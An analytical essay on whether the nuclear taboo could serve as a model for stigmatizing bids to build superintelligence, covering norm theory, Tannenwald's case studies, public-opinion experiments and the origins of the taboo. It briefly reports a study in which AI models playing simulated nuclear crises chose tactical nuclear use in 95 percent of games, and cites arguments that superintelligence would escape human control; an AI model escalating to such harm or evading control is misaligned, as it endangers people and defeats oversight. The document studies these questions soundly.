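# The nuclear taboo as a model for norms against bids for superintelligence

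## Norms, taboos and bids for superintelligence

The nuclear taboo is the belief, held across much of the world, that it is wrong to use nuclear weapons first. No state has used one in war since August 1945, and one school of international-relations scholars attributes this partly to the taboo and partly to the fear of retaliation. American leaders in the 1950s expected the use of nuclear weapons to become accepted. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), a history of how the taboo arose, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept their use once people could get hold of them.

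Some people who fear advanced AI hope that governments, companies and scientists will come to see a race to build uncontrollable AI much as they now see a nuclear first strike. A similar stigma might also protect the facilities where companies build AI if rival states begin to consider bombing or sabotaging them.

### The terms

A norm is a shared standard of right and wrong conduct for actors of a given kind, such as states or scientists. For example, under the laws of war, armies do not treat captured medics as spoils. A norm can exist even when some actors break it, and Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, find evidence of norms in how actors justify breaking them. In the 1990s the United States kept using land mines in South Korea but explained why it had to. They argue that it would have had no need to explain if there were no norm against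 mines.

Stigma is disapproval that attaches to an act or object and discredits whoever does or holds it. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) set out to stigmatize nuclear weapons. According to E-International Relations' *The Nuclear Taboo and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons*, whose author took part in the campaign, ICAN deliberately cast both the weapons and their defenders as immoral pariahs. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning the weapons, but the nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks.

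A taboo is stronger than a norm. Tannenwald describes it as a particularly forceful prohibition that protects people from something they regard as dangerous, and says they expect awful or uncertain consequences from breaking it. Her everyday comparison is the Hindu taboo on eating beef. She adds that the nuclear taboo has a "bright line" because there is no middle ground between using one nuclear weapon and using none, and everyone can tell when a state has crossed it. By "taboo" she means the belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong, as distinct from the non-use that this belief may or may not explain.

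The rival explanation is deterrence, which is restraint out of fear of retaliation. A Soviet leader who spared New York because he expected to lose Moscow was deterred, whatever his moral view of nuclear weapons. Stigma and deterrence both lead to the weapons not being used, so the most useful evidence comes from conflicts in which the other side could not retaliate. Tannenwald claims that the taboo restrained leaders in those conflicts too.

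Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It remains a theoretical possibility, but a single system that beat the best physicists, negotiators and generals at their own work would count. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, place it well above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Campaigners tend to add conditions to the definition. Persuasion's June 2026 essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* applies the term to systems that are also fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. The difference would matter in a law, because if danger is part of the definition, a developer can always argue that its own system is safe and therefore not superintelligence.

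American officials now use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported on 22 September 2026 that President Trump wanted to drop the word "artificial". A subsequent executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The definition printed in BusinessToday's *'AI is like fake news'* refers to the existing statutory meaning of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That would include a service that recommends films. The usage may not last, and The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* reports that Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer in Melbourne, doubts it "will stick". While it lasts, it complicates efforts to stigmatize superintelligence. Finnemore and Sikkink count naming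 a problem among the main tools of a campaign for a new norm, and here a government has given the name of the feared technology to an entire industry it wants to promote. Below, "superintelligence" keeps its technical sense.

A bid for superintelligence is a deliberate effort by a company or state to build it before rivals do and before there is an accepted way to control it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something close to one in 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote its call for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Persuasion essay gives OpenAI as a company example, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, has described it as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Whether that amounts to a bid depends on whether OpenAI would build superintelligence before there is an accepted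 way to control it. Unlike a state that has just dropped a nuclear bomb, a company can therefore deny that it has broken the norm, by agreeing that reckless racing is wrong and saying that it will solve the control problem on the way.

### Using, acquiring, attacking

Talk of a nuclear taboo often runs together three acts that fall under quite different rules.

| Act | Nuclear case | AI counterpart |
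|---|---|---|
| Using the weapon | Exploding a nuclear weapon in war | Setting a superintelligence to work, or letting it loose |
| Acquiring the weapon | Building or obtaining a bomb | A bid for superintelligence |
| Attacking the place of manufacture | Bombing a reactor or enrichment plant | Striking or sabotaging a data centre, chip plant or AI laboratory |

The taboo, as Tannenwald describes it, covers only the first use of nuclear weapons. Nuclear states may still own them and openly prepare to fire them, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 separately forbids most other states from acquiring them. A bid for superintelligence is an act of acquisition, so its closest nuclear analogue is the norm behind the NPT, and the record of non-use since 1945 is only indirectly relevant.

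People who want to stop superintelligence mostly target its development. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* proposes that the great powers announce that they will treat any attempt to build one as a threat to their survival. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban its development, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Tallarita (2026) also focuses on development in *Why would anyone build it?*, where he uses the Manhattan Project to help understand AI developers and asks why physicists kept making something they knew could wipe out humanity.

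There is a reason to stigmatize bids for superintelligence rather than particular uses of it. A state can own a bomb for decades without using it, so the nuclear taboo can apply to use alone. The Persuasion essay argues that superintelligent systems would be agents pursuing their own objectives, beyond human control. If that is right, completing such a system is itself the dangerous act. If developers do learn to control these systems, use becomes a separate decision again, and a stigma on particular uses would make more sense. The case for stigmatizing bids therefore depends on a technical forecast about control, while the case against nuclear first use did not require one.

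Attacks on AI facilities remain hypothetical. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that rivals might take extreme preventive action against the United States if they saw its AI development as a severe enough threat, even if AI could not deliver the dominance they feared. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would strike data centres, since the leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons and it is hard to imagine either going to war over apparently harmless activity. But they do not rule out strikes, particularly if one side's AI were visibly improving itself quickly. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. A stigma against attacking AI facilities may therefore conflict with a stigma against bids for superintelligence, because a coalition that means to stop every bid in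 "self-defense" needs the option of attack.

### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink give the standard account of how a norm spreads from a few enthusiasts to near-universal acceptance. They describe a life cycle with three stages (emergence, cascade and internalization) and a tipping point between the first two.

During emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people or groups who campaign for a new norm) try to persuade states one by one. Henry Dunant, a Genevese banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. Entrepreneurs need an organization to work from, and they always have to contend with existing beliefs. Dunant had to persuade commanders that they could not use captured doctors however they liked. Some campaigners deliberately break the current rules of good behaviour, as the suffragettes did when they smashed windows and refused to pay taxes.

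A norm reaches its tipping point when a critical mass of states has adopted it. In the studies that Finnemore and Sikkink draw on, this rarely happens before about a third of all states have done so. Women's suffrage took from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930 to reach twenty states, and no country in that period adopted it without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, when domestic pressure was no longer necessary. The norm against land mines spread much faster. Sixty states backed a ban by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 had joined the Ottawa treaty that December.

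In the cascade, states adopt the norm because other states have. Norm leaders praise states that join and censure those that don't, sometimes backing their censure with sanctions. Governments comply because they want to belong and to look legitimate to their own citizens, and because their leaders want to be well regarded. In the final stage, internalization, people stop arguing about the norm and follow it out of habit. Few people today, for example, debate whether women should vote. Professional training helps people internalize norms because it teaches doctors or soldiers what to value as well as what to do.

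Many norms never reach a tipping point. Many of the same people who won women's suffrage also ran a powerful international campaign against alcohol, which never reached one. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or criteria for predicting when it will. The one-third figure is a pattern observed in a small number of campaigns, most of them successful.

Which states join matters as well as how many. In the life cycle model, a critical state is one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. The land-mine norm cascaded even though the United States refused to sign the treaty, because having fewer states use mines was still a gain. A norm against bids for superintelligence could not survive a refusal by the United States or China, the two countries at the frontier, because the one that refused could keep building what everyone else had given up.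 The model also describes the conduct of states, whereas private companies do much of the building.

Scholars disagree about whether a norm's content affects its chances of success. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink think that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well when the chain from cause to effect is short. Others stress clear and specific wording. Richard Price objects that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many weapons that nobody banned, so history and politics must explain the ban. On Keck and Sikkink's view, a bid for superintelligence is a poor candidate for such a norm because the causal chain from the bid to the harm is long and disputed. If Price is right, campaigners have more scope to establish a norm, but their success is harder to predict.

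### The argument

The case for taking the nuclear taboo as a model comes down to this:

1. Stigma, and not deterrence alone, has restrained states from using nuclear weapons.
2. Researchers can identify the conditions that produced the stigma.
3. Those conditions already hold, or people can create them, for bids for superintelligence or for strikes on AI facilities.
4. Therefore such a stigma is a realistic aim.

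The next section tests premise 1 against the record of non-use. Premise 2 depends on the sections about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which cover whether a stigma needs a catastrophe to start it, and about the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. Premise 3 could fail in the most ways. For bids, it requires an act that stands out from everyday AI, scientists willing to campaign, a profession willing to punish (as scientists were after He Jiankui edited the genomes of babies), companies that care about their reputations, and rules that the Global South does not regard as rigged. Each of these has its own section. For strikes, it depends on the existing rules on attacking nuclear plants and on whether states can condemn sabotage while threatening it. The section on the open pursuit of superintelligence covers whether bids carry any stigma today, and the last section discusses the conclusion, 4.

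Much of the disagreement over premise 3 concerns what states want. The former British defence secretary Des Browne (2026) argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* (January 2026) describes a trap in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other getting it first even more. Both descriptions could be true. If Browne's holds, self-interest provides most of the restraint and a stigma only has to supplement it. In the Lowy Institute's version, the stigma has to restrain governments that believe their own survival is at stake, which is much harder.

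### Nuclear lessons in AI research

Researchers have been drawing on nuclear history for AI policy for about a decade. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language papers and reports that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up their reference lists. A work qualified if AI risk or governance was its main subject, if it engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and if it made recommendations. She sorted them into four problem areas:

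- Early development and governance, where authors study the years around the first bomb. Many take a warning from the Baruch Plan for international control, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance.
- International security and strategy, including deterrence and technology races. Most scholars here decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is not a weapon system.
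- International institutions and agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the favourite model, and the difficulty of verifying anything about software is the usual objection.
- Domestic safety regulation, with lessons from nuclear power on liability, licensing and incident reports. This group is the most optimistic.

Her central finding is that the analogy can be useful even if nuclear weapons and AI are not closely similar. It provides concepts for describing strategic problems and warnings from approaches that failed. It also makes radical proposals discussable, because serious people once made equally radical ones about the bomb. The differences between the two cases are often what make the warnings useful, because they can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

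This is a fair defence of the literature, but it doesn't apply to the three-premise argument. Premise 3 is that conditions which produced a stigma in one field can produce it in another, and that does require the two fields to be similar in the relevant ways. Hatz makes much the same point when she separates her three functions from the direct transfer of policies. Her sample also consists of works by people who already thought the nuclear case worth using, so it can show how they use the analogy but not how often it misleads them. Stigma isn't one of her four areas either, and most of this research concerns treaties, agencies and strategy.

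Several differences between nuclear weapons and AI are commonly cited. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy. AI is software, so it is hard to detect, count or verify, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, which has no real nuclear parallel. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. AI also changes faster than institutions can respond, and in directions that are hard to foresee. Many authors believe Hiroshima produced agreement about the risks of nuclear weapons, and no such agreement exists for AI. Some of these differences damage a stigma more than others. Difficulty with verification makes some treaties unworkable, but people can disapprove of an act without inspectors. AI's general usefulness is a more serious problem, because a stigma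 needs an object that people can shun, and hardly anyone proposes to shun AI as such.

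## Whether a taboo explains the non-use of nuclear weapons

Premise 1 is that stigma, and not deterrence alone, has restrained states from using nuclear weapons. The main evidence is in Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), which draws on declassified American records, memoirs and interviews with policymakers. She thinks nobody can explain the overall pattern of non-use without the taboo, and that someone would probably have used nuclear weapons during the Cold War if there had been no stigma. But she doesn't think the taboo explains most of the non-use, and she allows that luck played a part.

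### What the taboo is supposed to do

Tannenwald distinguishes three effects of norms. A regulative effect constrains something people could do anyway. In this case, the taboo forbids using nuclear weapons first. A constitutive effect changes how people classify things or see themselves. Because of the taboo, officials came to put nuclear weapons in a separate category of "weapons of mass destruction" and to regard restraint as part of being a "civilized" state. A permissive effect is an unintended by-product. When people concentrate their disapproval on one kind of weapon, they pay less attention to others that may do as much damage.

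Tannenwald separates the taboo from material explanations by looking at how officials argued in private. If only material factors mattered, they would have talked about retaliation, escalation, targets and the size of the stockpile. If the taboo mattered too, they should also have engaged in what she calls "taboo talk". Some of this is instrumental, as when a president who sees nothing wrong with the bomb treats other people's revulsion as a reason not to use it. Some is substantive, as when he thinks that using it would simply be wrong. She also tracks the burden of proof, meaning which side had to justify itself.

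In all four of Tannenwald's cases, the United States was fighting an enemy that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. These cases are her strongest evidence because fear of nuclear retaliation explains little of any restraint. She also points to restraint by Britain in the Falklands and by the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. The restraint need not come from a taboo, though, and most of the disagreement is about what else could explain it.

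### Four American wars

Neither deterrence nor the taboo gives a reason to expect restraint in 1945, because Japan had no bomb and the taboo did not yet exist. The United States destroyed two cities, and the burden of justification fell on the few officials who had doubts. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. Years of firebombing had already weakened objections to killing civilians, and 80 percent of Americans surveyed after the war approved of the atomic attacks. Since both theories fit this case, it is useful mainly as a baseline for what came later.

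During the Korean War, deterrence still gave the United States little reason for restraint, because the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 but could barely threaten it. If a taboo was forming, we would expect officials to have cited it or complained about it, and they did both. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that world opinion would react far worse to an atomic attack than to a conventional one with the same military results, because the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When President Truman let slip at a press conference that atomic weapons were under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington. Truman also refused to attack a dam on the Yalu River after the air force chief reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy it.

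President Eisenhower had fewer scruples. His National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons seven times in the spring of 1953. He regarded them as just another weapon, and agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons" would have to go. This is some of Tannenwald's best evidence that the taboo existed, because the meetings were private, so he was not bluffing an enemy, and men who wanted to be rid of a taboo had no reason to invent one. It is less clear how far the taboo held them back. In May 1953 the council approved a contingency plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks broke down, and a few weeks later China accepted terms. Tannenwald concedes that non-use depended partly on Chinese restraint, and claims only that the taboo bought time by preventing casual use of the bomb.

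Vietnam is a harder test, because the United States lost the war without using its nuclear weapons, even though there were plenty of targets, including ports, bridges and railways. Deterrence predicts, at most, some caution about drawing in China or the Soviet Union, while a stronger taboo predicts that officials would not want to consider the bomb at all. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little to do with the decision not to use them. Officials did worry about a conventional war with China, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff rated that risk lower than the politicians did. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, has said that he privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy relied on a threat to do so.

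One odd piece of evidence comes from Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation who tried to interest Washington in small nuclear weapons for Vietnam. In 1965 he described to State Department planners hypothetical designs in which a nuclear explosion would only propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives, so the effects on the target would be purely conventional. The planners unanimously opposed them, even a version in which the nuclear explosion took place in the United States. Worries about radiation or civilian deaths on the battlefield can't explain that reaction. Cohen concluded that the political taboo was on detonating a nuclear explosive "in anger", wherever and however one did it.

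President Nixon was more like Eisenhower. In 1969 his staff drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge protests that October. Tannenwald infers that he probably did not think using nuclear weapons was wrong, but that other people's abhorrence of it constrained him. This inference is a bit shaky because the protesters opposed the whole war and did not know about a nuclear option.

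Deterrence again predicts no barrier to using nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The taboo predicts that leaders would by then take non-use for granted, and they mostly did. When the defense secretary asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. Tannenwald accepts that this was not a severe test, because the coalition could win without nuclear weapons.

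The Gulf War is better evidence for the permissive effect. Coalition forces used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to a small nuclear explosion. They also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, which indirectly caused many civilian deaths. Officials said they could do equivalent damage without the moral problems of using nuclear weapons.

### The rival explanations

Mutual deterrence looks most convincing as an explanation where the danger was greatest, between the superpowers, but Tannenwald sets those cases aside. She studies wars that the United States could accept not winning. Even the officials she credits with the strongest convictions made an exception when the stakes were higher. Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War, wrote that he would never have taken part in ordering a first strike, "with the possible exception" of a massive Soviet conventional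 attack on Western Europe. That attack never came, so nobody knows whether the taboo would have held.

The political scientist John Mueller goes further and argues that nuclear weapons were irrelevant, because industrialized countries had been growing less willing to fight major wars since the First World War. In her 2007 book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald replies that smaller wars were still common, and that deterrence is worst at explaining why nuclear weapons weren't used in them.

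A third possibility is that nuclear weapons weren't very useful. In Korea, the Joint Chiefs saw few good targets and wanted to save a small stockpile for Europe. An exercise in the autumn of 1951 confirmed that it was hard to find massed enemy troops in time. Tannenwald answers that officers who favoured nuclear use tended to see targets, while those who opposed it tended not to. She also thinks that Truman's distaste for the bomb had slowed preparations for using it on the battlefield. She may well be right, but this makes her thesis harder to test, because a lack of targets or trained crews can then count as an effect of the taboo. Vietnam, where targets were plentiful, is better evidence for her thesis than Korea.

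The economist Thomas Schelling offered an explanation for non-use that doesn't require moral belief. He saw "no nuclear weapons" as a focal point, an outcome that people converge on without negotiating because each expects the others to do the same. Limits such as "only small nuclear weapons" or "only against troops" can't serve as focal points, since each side would have to guess where the other drew the line. Dulles complained that the distinction between small nuclear weapons and conventional ones was false, but Schelling argued that it was real because people believed in it. On this view, a leader may respect the line merely because he can't tell where escalation would stop once he had crossed it.

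T. V. Paul's explanation, the tradition of non-use, is the closest to Tannenwald's. He argues that leaders hold back because they care about their reputation and expect the public to disapprove, which he calls self-deterrence, and that each decision not to use the bomb reinforces the practice. Paul and Tannenwald predict nearly the same behaviour, but if the benefits of nuclear use became large enough, a prudent leader would break with tradition, whereas a leader who held a real taboo would resist even considering it. Eisenhower and Nixon fit Paul's account better, and McNamara fits Tannenwald's.

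There may also be less to explain than either of them supposes. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) raises the possibility of survivorship bias, since we can only observe crises that ended without nuclear use. The study had AI models play out simulated nuclear crises, and 95 percent of the games involved tactical nuclear use. That is evidence about the models and not about presidents, who, as the paper notes, may have been restrained by fear and by images of Hiroshima. Survivorship bias is a fair concern for crises such as Cuba in 1962, where nuclear use might have left few people to study it. It is much less of a concern for Korea or Vietnam, because historians would have survived to record the use of a few small bombs on supply lines.

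### Testing the public

If the taboo is a widespread belief, surveys should detect it. Ordinary polls do suggest that attitudes have changed. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, published in War on the Rocks, compares polls from 1945 and 2015 on the use of atomic bombs against Japan. In 1945, 4.5 percent of Americans opposed using any, while in 2015, 14.4 percent did and another 31.6 percent would have preferred a demonstration over an unpopulated area. *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) reports that 81 percent of a nationally representative sample in Italy considered nuclear weapons fundamentally different from conventional ones and always wrong to use.

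People answering such polls don't have to give anything up. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested what happens when nuclear weapons have an advantage. According to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, the polling firm YouGov recruited five groups of about 150 Americans, who read an invented news story about terrorists in Syria with stolen nuclear weapons. One group read that a nuclear strike and a conventional strike each had a 90 percent chance of success, while others read that the nuclear strike had better odds. Willingness to use nuclear weapons rose dramatically when the nuclear strike had the advantage. Those who still objected seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies.

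This counts against a taboo in the strict sense. According to Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), a belief that something is taboo should not shift easily with the costs and benefits of doing it. Paul and Schelling would predict the fear of precedent.

A second experiment, reported in Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), put more lives at stake. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans was surveyed about a hypothetical war with Iran. They could continue a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing a city. The researchers varied the weapon and the number of civilian deaths. When the bombing would kill 100,000 civilians, 67 percent preferred a conventional strike to the invasion and 55.6 percent preferred a nuclear one, according to The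 National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. The gap of about eleven points is a rough measure of how much the word "nuclear" put people off.

Approval stayed close to 60 percent when the survey raised the death toll from the nuclear strike to two million. Sagan told an audience that he thought this result was politically very significant, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). In another version, respondents could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader stay on as a figurehead. Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* reports that 40 percent still favoured dropping the bomb.

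Critics doubt that people would give the same answers in a real crisis. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object in *The Trump Taboo Test* that the scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that the Joint Chiefs gave no advice in Sagan's scenarios, whereas in reality foreign-policy elites would probably speak out as soon as anyone seriously suggested a nuclear strike. Later experiments partly support these doubts. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found that support for bombing the Iranian city fell when they reminded people of the ethical and legal rules against targeting civilians, and Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of a nuclear blast also reduced support.

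Battistelli and Farruggia explain the conflict between polls and experiments differently. They argue that a standard survey measures people's considered opinions, while an experiment puts them in a simulated emergency and measures their emotional reactions. Both the opinions and the reactions may be genuine. But a president deciding whether to use the bomb would be in an emergency, so the experiments are probably the better guide to how much public resistance he would meet.

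### Officials and the public

Members of the public don't launch nuclear weapons, so the taboo could be strong among leaders even if it is weak among voters. Press and colleagues suspected that elites were not very different from the public. More recent research has found significant gaps, with elites strongly averse to nuclear use even when it would bring major military advantages. Participants in wargames have also often been reluctant to recommend it.

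The two groups are not independent, however. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) surveyed British members of parliament and American and British government employees in policy roles, and asked them to imagine advising their president or prime minister. In the main scenario, Iran ignores a warning and attacks bases in the region with nerve agents, killing about 4,700 American or British troops and 6,100 local civilians. The leader can respond with nuclear or conventional missiles, and the nuclear option is more likely to destroy Iran's chemical stockpile. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public would support a nuclear response, and others that 81 percent would oppose it.

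| Sample | Respondents | Likely to advise nuclear use if the public is opposed | Likely to advise it if the public is in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 420 | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 406 | 26% | 42% |
| UK members of parliament | 103 | 19% | 35% |

The effect was clear in both groups of government employees. It was about as large among members of parliament but narrowly missed statistical significance, most likely because the sample was small. The reply that leaders are more restrained than voters is therefore only a partial answer, because public support for nuclear use would make officials more willing to recommend it.

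A third of the American officials would probably have advised a nuclear first strike on a country without nuclear weapons, against the wishes of four-fifths of the public. That is hard to reconcile with a norm that makes nuclear use unthinkable. But in the survey's scenario, a chemical attack had killed thousands of American troops, and few of these officials are likely to be involved in an actual decision. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform, and describe the sample as a trade-off between seniority and numbers.

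### Threats since 2022 and repair

Tannenwald was already worried about the taboo before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In her essay in Tannenwald and Acton's *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, she argues that smaller and more accurate warheads are eroding the line between nuclear and conventional weapons that Schelling thought so important. Their designers want to spare civilians, but killing fewer civilians also makes a warhead more tempting to use first.

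Russian officials have repeatedly made nuclear threats since 2022. Michal Smetana and colleagues note that many appeared only in Russian-language media, and suggest that the aim may have been to build domestic support for nuclear use. So far, this doesn't seem to have worked. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* summarizes a 2025 study by Smetana and Michal Onderco, whose experiment on a representative sample of Russians found that approval of nuclear strikes on NATO countries had not changed significantly since before the invasion of Ukraine.

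This stability is less reassuring than it sounds. Smetana and Onderco attribute it to two changes that offset each other, with Russians becoming more used to the idea of nuclear use but also more afraid of NATO retaliation. If they are right, the share who object on moral grounds may have shrunk while the share deterred by fear has grown, without changing the total.

Threats do not break the taboo, which covers only use. American officials made veiled nuclear threats against Iraq in 1991 with no intention of carrying them out. Threats can still weaken a taboo by getting people to discuss what they once refused to consider. Russia's restraint in Ukraine resembles Tannenwald's cases, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. But Russia's leaders also have to worry about what NATO would do, so we can't tell how much of their restraint is due to the taboo.

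If a state used a nuclear weapon, the taboo would not necessarily collapse. Tannenwald thinks that norms can survive violations but erode as violations accumulate, so the taboo's survival would depend largely on the response. Some argue that nuclear retaliation might restore deterrence but could not restore the taboo, because it would confirm that nuclear weapons are a legitimate tool of policy. They would instead combine diplomatic, economic and conventional military measures. Others have suggested that a nuclear reprisal might preserve the taboo by punishing whoever broke it.

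The survey of officials suggests that it would be difficult to respond to a nuclear attack without using nuclear weapons. When the scenario was a North Korean nuclear attack on an aircraft carrier group and the port of Busan, officials were more willing to advise using nuclear weapons than in the Iran case. Public opinion also mattered less, and its effect was statistically significant only among British government employees. A campaign to keep the public opposed to nuclear use would therefore do less to prevent a second use than a first.

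### What a sceptic and a believer can both accept

Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon saw little wrong with using nuclear weapons but still treated other people's revulsion as a serious drawback, which sceptics of the taboo have to explain. Paul's account includes that drawback too, since a leader can only fear for his reputation if somebody would condemn him. But anyone who thinks the taboo explains non-use has to accept that most of the American public would approve of nuclear use to save American troops, and that some leaders who held the taboo made exceptions for the gravest cases.

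Both can therefore accept a weaker version of premise 1, in which stigma gave governments more reason not to use nuclear weapons and helped to prevent their use in wars where defeat was bearable. It is unknown whether stigma could restrain a government that believed its survival was at stake, because deterrence was also operating in the conflicts where a government was most likely to believe this. This matters for bids for superintelligence because governments may come to see losing the race as a threat to their survival, and stigma may have to restrain them without the help of a rival's ability to retaliate.

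## Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the need for a catastrophe

Premise 2 is that researchers can identify the conditions that produced the stigma on nuclear weapons. The most obvious candidate is the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If a taboo needs a catastrophe of that kind, a stigma on bids for superintelligence may not form until AI has killed a great many people, which could be too late. The history is a little more encouraging, because the bombings alone did not produce the nuclear taboo.

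### Approval in 1945

About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings, according to Tannenwald's 2005 article (her earlier article cites a poll that gives 80 percent). By 1994 approval had fallen to slightly more than half, while the share who criticized Truman's decision had risen from about 19 percent to about 40 percent. She suggests that the taboo helped cause this decline, because Americans judged the 1945 bombings more harshly as nuclear weapons lost their legitimacy.

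The death toll doesn't explain the taboo either. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately in Hiroshima, and no comparable taboo on incendiary bombs followed. At first, only pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists protested against the atomic bombings. Radiation might have set the bomb apart, but it did not become a major public issue until the 1950s, partly because the War Department and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, played down the evidence of radiation sickness. They seem to have worried that people would compare the bomb to poison gas, which was already widely condemned.

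Successful weapons usually gain acceptance, and for most of the 1950s American leaders expected nuclear weapons to do the same. In October 1953 the Eisenhower administration decided to treat them "as available for use as other munitions". The following year, NATO adopted a policy of using small nuclear weapons first in response to a conventional Soviet attack. Dulles argued publicly for several years that such weapons could be used without vast destruction. As late as 1958, Lieutenant General James Gavin, who had promoted battlefield nuclear weapons within the army, predicted that their cost, effectiveness and ease of handling would make them conventional.

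### Four pathways to a taboo

By then the campaign to have the bomb treated as an ordinary weapon was failing. Tannenwald traces the taboo to four processes, or "pathways", only some of which depended on what had happened in 1945.

She begins with societal pressure, in which campaigners and international organizations force governments to defend or change their policies. The event that did most to start this pressure was the United States' test of a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its yield of 15 megatons was about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and more than twice what its designers had predicted. Fallout landed on more than two hundred Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

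The Bravo test killed far fewer people than the wartime bombings, but it helped turn nuclear weapons into a health problem for people living far from any war. People who had thought of the bomb as a very large explosive began to think of it as more like a poison. Scientists had already found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products by July 1953. The largest protests of the period were about fallout from American and Soviet tests. Albert Schweitzer, the physician and humanitarian, made radio appeals against testing from 1957, and some protesters sailed into the test zones.

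Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been giving testimony for years by this time. John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which filled an issue of *The New Yorker* in August 1946, followed six of them and had a huge readership, but the public remained fairly quiet about the bomb. In Japan, the American occupation censored accounts of its effects. In October 1949, citizens of Hiroshima broke the occupation's rules to hold the first rally that openly demanded abolition. After the Bravo test, a petition against nuclear weapons collected more than thirty million signatures in Japan, and in 1956 survivors founded a national organization, Nihon Hidankyo. When the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded it the Peace Prize in 2024, the committee said survivors had contributed greatly to establishing the nuclear taboo. Their testimony probably mattered a great deal, but it needed a movement to spread it, and that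 movement grew out of fear of fallout.

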